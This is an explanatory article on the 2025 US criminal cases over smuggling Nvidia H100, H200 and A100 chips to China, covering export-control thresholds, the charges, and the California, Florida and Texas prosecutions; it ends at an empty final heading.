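# US prosecutions for smuggling Nvidia H100 and H200 chips to China, 2025

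## The export rules and the charges prosecutors used

In 2025 federal prosecutors in Los Angeles, Tampa and Houston brought criminal cases against people and small companies accused of sending Nvidia's data-center chips to China without export licenses. The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* (2025) announced the early August arrests of the Los Angeles defendants, Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who ran the company ALX Solutions. The department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) reports that agents arrested Hon Ning Ho, Brian Curtis Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen on November 19 in the Tampa case, which centers on a company named Janford Realtor. In Houston, an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper led to charges against Alan Hao Hsu, his company Hao Global and Fanyue Gong, and to charges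 against Benlin Yuan on November 28.

### The chips and why Washington restricted them

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, does many calculations in parallel. This suits it to training AI models, which consists largely of multiplying very large tables of numbers. The A100 (2020), H100 (2022) and H200 (2024) are Nvidia GPUs for data centers. Each is more capable than the one before, though the H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. They are often shipped inside larger hardware. Nvidia mounts eight of them on a circuit board called a baseboard, and companies such as Supermicro build the boards into servers. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), the sworn statement of a Commerce Department agent that opened the case against Yuan, lists single GPUs, baseboards and complete servers under three different export classifications. All three need a license for China, so the requirement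 applies whether a GPU is shipped alone or inside a server.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, gave its reasons for the restriction in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It said China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning and logistics, run autonomous military systems, and improve calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also objected to AI surveillance of Chinese citizens "without regard for basic human rights".

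BIS could have kept adding Chinese institutions to its existing blacklists, but it chose to control the chip itself. Elsewhere in the same rule, BIS justified limits on American help to Chinese chipmakers by arguing that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry makes it hard to tell which goods will end up in a forbidden use. The argument also applies to a finished GPU, which works the same way in a hospital and in a weapons laboratory. Some in American industry thought the control was too broad. One member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American chips.

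### The performance thresholds

The 2022 rule added entry 3A090 to the Commerce Control List, the government's catalogue of sensitive goods, effective October 21 of that year. The entry covered a chip if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and if its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handled, was at least 4,800. BIS gave the example of a chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, since 300 × 16 = 4,800.

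Nvidia's published figures for the A100 are 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a score of 4,992 (312 × 16), and a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. It is very unlikely that BIS drew the line there by chance. The H100 and H200 score about 15,800.

Because a chip had to meet both conditions, slowing its links was enough to take it outside the rule. Nvidia did this with the A800 and H800, which it made for Chinese customers. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from November 17, 2023, therefore dropped the link-speed condition and relied on a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

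TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS means trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second, and the 2 is there because the industry counts each step as two operations. For the A100 the result is again 4,992. Under the 2023 rule, a data-center chip falls into the top category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its "performance density" is at least 5.92. Performance density is the TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic in square millimeters. A chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600 would meet the density test if that area were about 270 square millimeters or less. Without the density test, a buyer could get the same computing power by combining more small chips.

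Fox's affidavit treats the 2022 and 2023 tests as one, but this doesn't weaken the case because the A100, H100 and H200 exceed the thresholds in both rules. The defendants also had no obvious exemption. The 2023 rule created one for certain advanced chips after notice to BIS, but it excluded data-center chips in the top category. The defendants could have applied for a license, but BIS would have reviewed the application under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would refuse by default. In January 2026, BIS moved to case-by-case review for the H200 in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), but kept the license requirement.

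### Why a sale to Malaysia was different

The 2022 rule required a license for exports to China, which in US export law includes Hong Kong, but not to most other countries. The 2023 rule extended the requirement to three groups of countries that the regulations label D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for some friendly countries in those groups. D:5 lists the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The requirement did not cover Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Taiwan. An American dealer could sell an H100 to a customer in Ohio, or to a Malaysian company for use in Malaysia, without asking BIS, but shipping one to Shenzhen required a license that BIS would probably refuse.

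A chip's actual destination mattered under the export regulations, which treat goods that only pass through Malaysia on their way to China as exports to China. The regulations also cover reexports, so a Malaysian buyer who resold the chip to a Chinese company would need an American license for the resale.

Since November 17, 2023, these chips have also required a license when the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if its data center is in a third country. BIS gave the example of a Chinese cloud provider operating abroad. Exporters later asked whether this rule still applied, and BIS confirmed that it did in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig explained in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) that the requirement covers such buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates.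 Before November 17, 2023, a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could generally buy H100s lawfully for use in Malaysia, unless the company was on a blacklist. This could matter for the earliest shipments in the Los Angeles case, where the alleged conduct goes back to October 2022.

The rules therefore depended heavily on what the exporter declared about itself and its customer. For a shipment worth $2,500 or more, or one that needs a license, the exporter or its agent files a declaration through a government system, listing the contents, destination and other details. If the declaration lists Malaysia as the destination and "no license required", no licensing officer has reviewed the sale beforehand. The declaration's accuracy may depend on what happens to the goods after they arrive.

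For a few months in 2025, BIS seemed likely to close this gap. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published on January 15 and usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended the license requirement for the most capable chips to all countries, with exceptions. Most companies were due to comply from May 15 (JD Supra, 2025). On May 13, BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule and tell its officials not to enforce it in the meantime (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*).

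The AI Diffusion Rule had still not been formally repealed in mid-2026 (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls*, 2026). Commerce repealed it that November (Gayed, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, 2026) and also imposed a license requirement on Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). In practice, then, an honest sale to a Malaysian-owned buyer needed no license at any point in the alleged schemes, and a dishonest version of the same sale looked identical on paper.

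### The offenses and their penalties

The main charge comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which gives BIS most of its powers. Prosecutors have combined it with charges under older laws on smuggling and money laundering.

| Offense | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum prison term per count |
|---|---|---|
| ECRA violation (50 U.S.C. 4819) | The item needed a license for its real destination; the defendant exported it without one, tried to, or caused someone else to; the defendant acted willfully | 20 years |
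| Conspiracy to violate ECRA | Two or more people agreed to export without a required license, and the defendant joined them knowingly and willfully | 20 years |
| Smuggling from the United States (18 U.S.C. 554) | The defendant knowingly sent goods out of the country contrary to law, or bought, sold, hid or helped to move them beforehand, knowing that the export would be unlawful | 10 years |
| Money laundering (18 U.S.C. 1956) | Depending on the count, the defendant moved money across the border to promote a listed crime, or knowingly dealt in criminal proceeds in order to promote or hide one | 20 years |

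ECRA lists attempt and conspiracy alongside the completed offense, with the same maximum sentence, while the general federal conspiracy statute has a five-year limit. Prosecutors can therefore charge the full offense even when agents seize the chips before they leave the country. The smuggling statute has a lower maximum but covers more people, because its second half applies to anyone who handles the goods before export and knows what is planned, such as a warehouse operator or a middleman.

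The money laundering statute covers disguising criminal proceeds, but it also punishes sending money into the United States from abroad to promote certain listed crimes, including smuggling goods out of the country. A Chinese customer's payment for chips can therefore be laundering even if the customer earned the money legally. Among the charging papers described here, only the Tampa indictment includes such counts, and the Justice Department points to wire transfers from China that allegedly funded the purchases. Knowingly filing false export information is a separate crime under 13 U.S.C. 305, with a maximum sentence of five years.

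Actual sentences are usually far below the statutory maximum. The maximums for the 18 counts Ho faces in Tampa add up to 330 years, but judges start from federal guidelines that take account of the type of offense and the defendant's record.

### What "willfully" means

BIS can impose a civil fine on an exporter who ships a controlled chip without a license, even by honest mistake, but a criminal conviction requires willfulness. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about unlicensed gun dealing, the Supreme Court held that a person acts willfully if they know their conduct is unlawful, even if they don't know which law forbids it. The federal appeals court that covers California applied the same standard to exports to Iran in *United States v. Mousavi* (2010). Prosecutors therefore do not have to show that a defendant knew about 3A090 or could calculate a TPP.

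Prosecutors have to rule out confusion, which is a believable defense in this field. One company or trade group told BIS that the 2022 rule was so complex that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculation anyway. A defendant might say he thought a server was an uncontrolled model, or that he believed the buyer in Kuala Lumpur was the real customer.

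False paperwork weakens that defense because someone who believes a shipment is legal has little reason to disguise it. A blank classification field, which Fox treats as a known method of concealment, could also result from a shipping clerk's carelessness. Covering Nvidia's labels with those of an apparently invented brand, as he alleges workers did in the Houston case, is much harder to explain innocently. Even then, the label is evidence only that somebody knew, and prosecutors must still connect that knowledge to the person on trial, who may never have seen the crate.

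The Justice Department alleges that Geng's and Yang's phones held messages about shipping through Malaysia to evade US export laws. Fox quotes a message asking Yuan to keep inspectors from mentioning China, to which he allegedly replied "Alright". If a jury accepts the messages as genuine, they are probably the best evidence of willfulness prosecutors could have. But investigators selected these passages, and Yuan's were translated from Mandarin. A defense lawyer can show the jury the rest of the conversation and dispute the translation.

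### From complaint to conviction

BIS employs criminal investigators as well as rule-writers, and its agents worked on all three cases. They worked with the FBI in Los Angeles, and with the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), which investigates cross-border crime, in Houston. In Tampa they worked with HSI and the Defense Criminal Investigative Service. The Justice Department decides whether to bring charges, through the local US attorney's office and a section of its National Security Division that specializes in export control.

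A federal case often begins with a complaint. An agent swears to a written account of the evidence, and a magistrate judge decides whether it shows probable cause, or reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed a crime. Fox states that his affidavit is "intended to show merely" probable cause and does not include everything he knows. The Los Angeles case also began with a complaint. To take a felony to trial, prosecutors normally need an indictment, which requires at least 12 members of a grand jury to find probable cause after hearing only the prosecutors' side. The Tampa defendants were already under indictment when they were arrested. A complaint or an indictment does not mean that a court has found the allegations true.

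A defendant who pleads guilty admits the offense in open court, usually under oath, and the judge must find a factual basis for the plea before entering judgment. A defendant who does not plead guilty goes to trial, where prosecutors must prove every element of the offense beyond reasonable doubt, ordinarily to a unanimous jury of 12. A guilty plea or a guilty verdict results in a conviction, and sentencing often follows months later. If one member of an alleged conspiracy pleads guilty to smuggling, prosecutors can call that person as a witness, but they still have to prove the case against each of the others.

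## The California and Florida cases and the route through Southeast Asia

Prosecutors in Los Angeles and Tampa describe much the same method. They say a small American company bought Nvidia chips in the United States and shipped them to Southeast Asia, where they needed no license, and the chips then went on to China. Sending goods through a third country on the way to their real destination is called transshipment. It is legal in itself, and much ordinary trade passes through Singapore this way, but the alleged crime is hiding that the chips were going on to China.

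### The route

Singapore and Malaysia have large data-center industries, so an order of several hundred GPUs for a customer there looks normal. The recipient on the shipping record may be a freight forwarder, a company that arranges transport, storage and customs paperwork for others. The American export record then covers only the shipment to the forwarder's warehouse. If the forwarder sends the GPUs on to China, that shipment appears in another country's customs records, which American officials don't routinely see.

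Malaysia tightened its export rules in the last month of the alleged California scheme. Since July 14, 2025, exporting high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia has required a permit and at least 30 days' notice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025). The chips that allegedly reached China in the Florida case had left the United States months before these rules took effect. The American license requirement followed in November 2026 and exempts buyers with headquarters in the United States.

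Later prosecutions suggest that the route was widely used. In one case, reported by Uko (2026) in *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, prosecutors allege that a California executive used false paperwork to send $300 million of Nvidia servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. In another, three people allegedly invented buyers in Thailand to support an order for 750 servers worth $170 million. One company's compliance controls stopped that purchase, according to Gerut (2026) in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*.

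### ALX Solutions

ALX Solutions, of El Monte, California, had three known employees, according to the court papers described in the BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China*. Geng handled its finances and Yang was its secretary. The papers do not name the third, its chief executive. Prosecutors say all three had "full decision-making authority and shipment coordination", but the complaint announced in August 2025 charged only Geng and Yang, each with violating ECRA. Agents arrested Yang on August 2 and Geng surrendered the same day.

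The founders set up the company shortly after the Commerce Department began requiring licenses for these chips in October 2022, and prosecutors date the illegal exports from that month. The timing fits a business set up to profit from the controls, since a license requirement makes chips scarcer in China and raises the price buyers there will pay. But the timing alone is weak evidence. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and demand for AI hardware soon jumped everywhere, so an honest reseller could also have opened that autumn.

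ALX bought more than 200 H100s from Super Micro, the California server maker, from at least August 2023 to July 2024 and declared that the end users were in Singapore and Japan, according to the complaint, as reported by Karen Freifeld of Reuters. Exports to those two countries did not require a license.

One invoice from 2023 came to $28,453,855, according to a later Reuters article that Devdiscourse reprinted as *Two Chinese nationals in California accused of illegally shipping Nvidia AI chips*. For 200 chips, that would be about $142,000 each, but a single H100 sold for perhaps $25,000 to $40,000. Either the invoice also covered other goods, or the count of 200 refers to something larger than single chips, such as eight-GPU servers.

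ALX told Super Micro that the customer on this invoice was in Singapore. A US export control officer stationed there could not verify that the chips had arrived, and found that the company did not exist at the listed location. The Commerce Department agent who swore the affidavit concluded from this that ALX appeared to have shipped the goods to "different end users". The missing customer suggests that the declaration was false, but it doesn't show where the servers went.

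Super Micro could lawfully sell H100s to a California company, and the declaration of a plausible foreign customer gave it less reason to ask questions. If prosecutors can prove that Geng or Yang knew the customer was fictitious, they will have good evidence of willfulness, even though the false statement went to a supplier rather than the government.

According to the Justice Department, ALX sent a shipment in December 2024 and at least 20 earlier ones to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. US customs checked the December shipment, which contained H100s and GeForce RTX 4090s. Prosecutors say ALX had labeled the contents falsely. Nvidia sells the RTX 4090 mainly as a graphics card for video games, but its TPP of roughly 5,300 exceeds the 4,800 threshold.

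Inspectors could see what was in this shipment, but for the earlier ones the department cites a review of export records, business records and company websites. Its announcement names no Chinese recipient for any of the earlier shipments, and the case that those goods were bound for China depends heavily on ALX's bank records and the defendants' phones.

Agents searched ALX's office in late July 2025 and seized both defendants' phones. Besides the messages about using Malaysia to evade the export laws, the affidavit quotes a text telling Yang to check H200 servers made by the Taiwanese company Quanta for a tracker. The sender, whose name the government redacted, added, "you must look for it carefully". The Citizen's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* reports the exchange.

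Like false paperwork, the text is damaging if genuine, but it is better evidence about the sender than about Yang. Prosecutors would want to show how she replied, or that she searched the servers.

### Payments from someone other than the recipient

Prosecutors said ALX received no payments from the companies it purportedly exported to. Its money came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China, including $1 million from a China-based company in January 2024.

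If a company in Malaysia receives a shipment of GPUs and pays nothing, and a company in China pays the exporter, the Chinese company is probably the real customer. A name on a shipping form is easy to invent, but a payment has to come from somebody with money, and the bank keeps its own record of who sent it. Investigators can compare the shipping and payment records without opening a crate or finding the chips.

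There are innocent explanations, some of them ordinary. Freight forwarders do not normally pay for the goods they carry, so the lack of payments from them proves little. It is more suspicious that no Singaporean or Malaysian customer appears behind the forwarder. BIS's published warning signs for exporters include a forwarder named as the final destination, for much the same reason. Even so, a real Malaysian customer might pay through an affiliate in Hong Kong, or a Chinese cloud company might pay for servers it plans to run in Malaysia.

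A defense based on the Chinese cloud company would be stronger for shipments before November 17, 2023, when the license requirement began to cover Chinese-owned buyers abroad. The $1 million payment arrived about two months after that date. If the payer was the buyer and the goods shipped after the change, leaving them in Malaysia would not have made the export legal. The defendants could still argue that they didn't know about the change, which would bear on whether they acted willfully.

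Prosecutors will also have to link payments to shipments. The department's announcement does not tie the $1 million payment of January 2024 to a particular shipment, and the payment is less than 4 percent of the $28.5 million invoice. A pattern of payments from China, with none from the declared customers, would be much stronger evidence than any single transfer.

### Janford Realtor

The Florida indictment covers September 2023 to November 2025 and describes a supply chain involving more people. Ho, Li and Chen allegedly found customers in China who wanted Nvidia GPUs. They placed orders through Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that Ho and Li owned and controlled, and through another American company that the indictment does not name. *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025) reports that Ho and others then bought the GPUs from American vendors,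 including Raymond's company. The chips went to China through Malaysia and Thailand.

The Justice Department says Janford never took part in a real estate transaction, and prosecutors call it a front company. It gave the vendors an American buyer, which made each purchase a domestic sale. But a real estate name was a poor disguise for exporting computer hardware. Gregory Kehoe, the US attorney in Tampa, called the business "a round peg in a square hole" in an interview for FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*. The station also reports that the firm's office address was fake and that Ho tried in May 2025 to rename it "Janford AI Solutions Realty". Prosecutors could argue that the new name was meant to make the exports look less odd. The defense could respond that a company hiding its trade in AI hardware would be unlikely to put "AI" in its name.

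The case against Raymond differs because his sales to Janford were domestic. It depends on whether he knew of the plan to export the chips, as prosecutors allege. The indictment describes him as chief executive and sole owner of an Alabama distributor licensed to sell Nvidia GPUs, and his LinkedIn profile lists a company called Bitworks. In their announcement, prosecutors accuse the four defendants together of lying about the chips' destination, but they quote no message from Raymond.

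The alleged conspiracy involved four exports:

- The first and second took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025.
- The third was to consist of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) supercomputers containing H100s. Law enforcement stopped it.
- The fourth was to consist of 50 separate H200s. Law enforcement stopped this one as well, and the government is seeking forfeiture of the chips, which would make them its property.

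The A100 was more than four years old when the first shipment left. By BIS's measure, 400 A100s have about the computing power of 126 H100s (400 × 4,992 ÷ 15,800). If each HPE machine held the usual eight GPUs, the two exports that agents stopped would have supplied 80 H100s and 50 H200s. Together, these newer chips have slightly more computing power than the 400 A100s that allegedly got through.

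Agents evidently knew of the Florida scheme before the third export was complete, but the department's announcement does not explain how they discovered it. The public account of the California case gives more detail, including a customs check and a failed visit to a customer's address.

### What the $3.89 million measures

Prosecutors allege that the Florida conspirators received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China to fund the scheme. Some press accounts describe this figure differently. OODA Loop's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China* gives it as the total value of the transactions, and FOX 13 reports that the defendants "made" nearly $4 million.

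The goods were probably worth more than the amount wired from China. At $10,000 each, a modest price for a new A100, the 400 that allegedly reached China would have cost $4 million, not counting any H100s or H200s. The amount wired isn't profit either, since the conspirators had to buy the chips. Janford paid Raymond's company nearly $2 million, according to *Nvidia china smuggling ai chips h200*, an article on the indictment that also describes fake shipping letters and contracts. That is about half the amount wired, though some of the payment could have come from other funds.

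The transfers also bear on the money laundering charges, which make up more than half of the counts against Ho and Raymond.

| Defendant | ECRA conspiracy | ECRA violations | Smuggling | Laundering conspiracy | Money laundering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 18 |
| Raymond | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 12 |
| Li | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Chen | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

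Ho faces four ECRA violations and there were four exports, so the grand jury probably charged him over all of them, Raymond over two, and Li and Chen over one each. OODA Loop describes Raymond as the leader, but the charges point more towards Ho.

### Responses from the defendants, Nvidia and the suppliers

None of the six defendants publicly answered the charges when they were announced. Lawyers for Geng and Yang did not respond to Reuters, and the judge took no pleas at the pair's first court appearance. Gerut got no reply from Raymond or Ho and could not reach Li or Chen.

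Raymond's LinkedIn profile listed him as chief technology officer of Corvex, an AI cloud company in Virginia, from October 2025. A Corvex spokesman told Gerut that the company "had no part in the activities" in the indictment. He said Raymond had been a consultant who was about to become an employee, and that Corvex had withdrawn the job offer.

Nvidia at first declined to comment on the California case, then said it showed that smuggling was "a nonstarter". The company said it sells mainly to well-known partners who help ensure compliance, and that diverted products get no service, support or updates. After the Florida arrests, a spokesperson called the export system "rigorous and comprehensive". In May 2026, Nvidia said its own due diligence had led to prosecutions.

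The allegations seem to conflict with the first of these claims. ALX allegedly bought its H100s from Super Micro, the kind of well-known partner Nvidia had in mind, and Raymond's firm was a licensed distributor. Losing support is a serious drawback for a buyer, especially for large systems that need regular maintenance, but if the indictment is right, it evidently did not deter whoever sent $3.89 million to Florida. Super Micro said it was "firmly committed to compliance" with the export rules and declined to discuss the California case.

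### Where the cases stand in December 2026

Little public information is available about the cases after the first hearings. In Los Angeles, a magistrate judge released Geng on a $250,000 bond and set a detention hearing for Yang on August 12, 2025. The court scheduled arraignment, where defendants normally enter a plea, for September 11. In Florida, Ho and Chen were in the Pinellas County Jail soon after their arrests.

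On December 1, 2026, EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) described five prosecutions with a total of 14 defendants, and mentioned guilty pleas, judgments and one decision excluding key evidence. At least three of the pleas came in cases other than the California and Florida ones. Hsu and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in Texas, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025). The third plea came from Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor linked to Super Micro, who admitted four counts in a separate case over that company's servers, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

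EconoTimes does not say which case produced the judgments or the ruling on evidence. The ruling would matter a great deal if it concerned the phones from ALX's office, which hold much of the known evidence of intent, but the article does not connect it to them. The article still describes the Janford scheme as an allegation by prosecutors, as Gerut did in May 2026.

Neither account mentions a plea, trial date, evidence ruling or sentence for any of the six defendants in California and Florida. There may still have been some, since reporters can miss a plea by a lesser-known defendant and courts sometimes seal agreements with people who cooperate. The dockets in Los Angeles and Tampa would settle the question. Without a confirmed conviction or acquittal, the claims against all six remain allegations.

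## The Texas case and the dispute over H200 policy

In Texas, unlike in California and Florida, one defendant has publicly admitted a crime. Alan Hao Hsu, a 43-year-old from the Houston suburb of Missouri City, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. The court papers stayed sealed until December 8, when the U.S. Department of Justice announced the pleas together with the charges against Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. The department said that between October 2024 and May 2025 Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. More than $50 million wired from China helped pay for them.

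Hsu pleaded guilty, but it is less clear which details he admitted. The U.S. Department of Justice's Washington office states as fact that he and others falsified shipping papers, while the version issued by its Houston office says they "allegedly" did. Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty.

### Hsu's orders from Lenovo

Hsu acted as a straw purchaser, buying chips for another party while claiming to be the real customer. He founded Hao Global in 2014 and left it inactive until October 2024, when he began buying chips while working from a vacant office suite, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. The Wire China reported in March 2026, based on court documents, that his supplier was Lenovo, the computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina.

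His first order was for 60 H100 baseboards at $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that an American customer would use them, but the real buyer was a Shenzhen company that the court papers don't name. On November 12, 2024, he traveled to North Carolina to inspect the goods, then supplied papers describing them as "Computer Servers". The goods left for Singapore on November 25 and went on to Hong Kong. Covering Katy News also reports that Hsu had acknowledged in writing that such products must stay in the United States unless the government licenses their export, which would have made it hard for him to convince a jury that he didn't know the rules.

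The buyer in the next deal was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company named in court papers filed in early 2026. Hao Global received $1.5 million from it on January 15, 2025, and by January 17 Hsu had paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards. This time he said an AI company in Thailand would use them.

The Wire China argues that a Shenzhen company called Shengda controls Fortune Global. The two have no ownership link on paper, but someone registered Fortune Global's website with a Shengda email address, and a supplier described Fortune Global in regulatory filings as a Shengda subsidiary. The complaint against Yuan supports part of this. In it, Fox cites public financial records that place an unnamed Hong Kong logistics company in the corporate network of an unnamed Shenzhen technology company.

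BIS agents stopped a shipment in Atlanta on February 24, 2025, the first under the $55.6 million deal. Lenovo told The Wire China that it had made a standard domestic sale to a customer who falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. Nothing in the court documents indicates that Lenovo took part in the smuggling.

### How many chips $160 million would buy

According to Texas Scorecard's *Feds Uncover Houston Operation Moving Advanced AI Technology to China*, prosecutors said Hsu's network moved "tens of thousands" of GPUs out of the country. In his first order, Hsu paid $10.8 million for 480 H100s (60 baseboards with eight each), or $22,500 per chip. At that price, $160 million would buy about 7,100 chips. To buy even 20,000 with that money, the price would have to be $8,000 each.

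The court papers confirm the estimate. Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025) reports that Hao Global agreed to buy 7,032 chips (3,872 H100s and 3,160 H200s) for $160,815,000. "Tens of thousands" is therefore wrong. Far fewer than 7,032 chips reached China, because that total includes chips that Hsu ordered but never received.

Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips got through, or roughly 2,200 chips. That estimate fits the other figures fairly well. Fox says Hsu bought at least $60 million of GPUs. The Wire China describes the Atlanta shipment as 32 baseboards, which would hold 256 chips worth about $6 million, leaving some $54 million. Covering Katy News says agents stopped 32 chips in Atlanta, but these would have cost only about $700,000. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered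 chips to China* (2025) quotes Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, as saying that agents had seized "millions of dollars of GPUs" from Hsu's scheme and prevented about $100 million more from leaving.

The department's separate figure of more than $50 million seized covers Nvidia hardware and cash from the whole operation, including goods that investigators have not publicly tied to Hsu.

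### Gong and the SANDKYAN labels

After the Atlanta seizure, Hsu began using warehouses around New York. Fox writes that GPUs from the Houston company reached one of them on March 15, 2025. The American firm that ran the warehouse was working for a Chinese logistics company, whose orders listed the number, weight and size of the pallets but not their contents. Workers known as "engineers" came and opened the boxes, and the goods then went to a shipping company for export.

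Gong, who owns a small technology company in Brooklyn, allegedly hired these workers. Christopher O'Neill, the BIS agent who swore the complaint against him, says their real job was to hide Nvidia's name under labels reading "SANDKYAN", a brand that agents could not find anywhere. O'Neill quotes a group chat whose title translates as "stick labels in warehouses". Early on April 29, 2025, Gong posted a warehouse address in Secaucus, New Jersey, and said there would be 60 units, apparently baseboards. That evening a member reported that the group had finished all 60. If each held eight H100s or H200s, the chips were worth about $11 million at the prices Hsu paid.

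The shipping company's export filings listed its goods as "adapter group", "adapter module" or "adapter board", the destination as a freight facility near Toronto's airport, and the exporter as a Colorado company. Agents who visited the Colorado company's address found a co-working space where nobody had heard of it. Agents also found a bill of lading for 23 pieces of "Sandkyan Adapter Group" going to the Hong Kong logistics company. They believe these were smuggled GPUs because the false description matches those in the export filings, but O'Neill does not say that anyone inspected them.

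The evidence that Gong ran the labeling crew looks strong. One worker told agents that Gong had sent him on four or five jobs, paid him by cash or check and lent him a car. It is less clear that Gong knew the chips were going to China, and the smuggling charge requires that he knew the export would be unlawful. The same worker said Gong never explained the purpose, though the worker suspected it was "not a good thing". The defense can also point out that agents had arrested this witness for entering the country illegally, which gave him a reason to please them.

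Gong also belonged to a chat group named after the Hong Kong logistics company and its "New York Equipment Label Changing Service". His membership connects him to a foreign client, but the messages O'Neill describes from that group were sent after agents took the chips. Prosecutors will probably rely more on the labels, since it is hard to think of a lawful reason to cover the trademark on a new $180,000 baseboard.

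### The undercover operation and Yuan

On May 10, 2025, agents received information about pallets of GPUs in the New Jersey warehouse. Two days later an undercover agent spent about an hour there and watched two workers apply SANDKYAN labels. He asked one of them in Mandarin why. The worker answered that it was for "export purposes" and then said they had better not discuss the details. Agents removed the goods the next day.

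The people waiting for the chips thought the undercover agent had stolen them. One, whom Fox calls Co-conspirator-4, offered him $1 million for their return, about 3 percent of their value, but wanted an inspection first. Yuan, the 58-year-old head of a Virginia data-center company whose parent company is in Beijing, allegedly helped arrange the inspection. At least four of the six inspectors worked for him. On May 27 they checked the boxes against a list that included 91 H200 baseboards, and the $1 million arrived in a Houston bank account that the government had set up. When three trucks came for the goods the next morning, BIS agents openly detained everything. They valued the baseboards and servers at about $30.3 million.

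Fox dates Yuan's entry into the conspiracy to May 21, eight days after agents had taken the chips. That timing alone does not give Yuan a defense. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Jimenez Recio* (2003) that a conspiracy does not automatically end because the government has secretly made it impossible to complete. In that case, police had seized a truckload of drugs before two of the defendants allegedly joined the plan.

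Yuan could more plausibly say he thought he was helping a business partner recover stolen property. A colleague in Beijing had told the chat group that the Hong Kong company was a "best friend" of their firm. But that does not explain why he allegedly agreed to keep the inspectors from mentioning China, which an owner trying to recover lawful property would have had little need for.

The few papers that agents found with the seized goods also complicate the connection with Hsu. They named a Massachusetts retailer as seller and an Australian company as a buyer of H200s, but did not name Hao Global. The Justice Department says Gong and Yuan "independently conspired" with the Hong Kong company and its associates, and neither complaint describes any contact between Hsu and either man. Hsu has agreed to cooperate, but he may be more useful as a witness about the Hong Kong client than about Gong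 and Yuan.

### The plan to explain the detained goods

On June 3, 2025, BIS asked for documents about the shipment. Fox alleges that Yuan and his colleagues then worked on a false account in which Yuan's company, or another American firm, was the real customer. A document circulated on June 6 included a question about which of two companies should appear as the seller. It described one of them, registered in Colorado, as a shell company that would not survive close scrutiny from BIS, and included a suggestion to build it a simple website. It also listed contracts and invoices that the group would have to fill in afterwards.

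These are some of the most damaging passages in either complaint, but Fox attributes the document to Co-conspirator-2, a senior employee of the Beijing parent, not to Yuan. Yuan replied in a voice message that the dates on some papers would be wrong if his company became the customer, and asked whether manipulating them wouldn't be "quite obvious". Prosecutors take this as advice on making the lie convincing. A defense lawyer could call it an objection and add that Yuan had earlier told colleagues to prepare an answer "based on the facts". Fox does not describe anyone giving BIS the false account of the New Jersey goods.

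The complaint also covers a separate batch of 85 A100s, worth about $663,000, in the Virginia office of Yuan's company. An employee there was secretly helping the government. When an associate of the Hong Kong company asked him to replace the Nvidia labels with false ones, a colleague told him that Yuan did not want this done because it could cause problems. The employee removed the real labels and gave them to agents, but did not attach the false ones.

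Agents followed the chips to a New Jersey warehouse that normally handled only imports, where they found the pallet labeled "Contactor controllers". The papers first listed a company in Germany as the recipient, but after the agents' visit they listed one in Taiwan. BIS stopped the shipment two days before it was due to fly. This episode may be better evidence than the inspection that Yuan knowingly helped with an export, because only the inspection depended on a government ruse.

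### The H200 announcement

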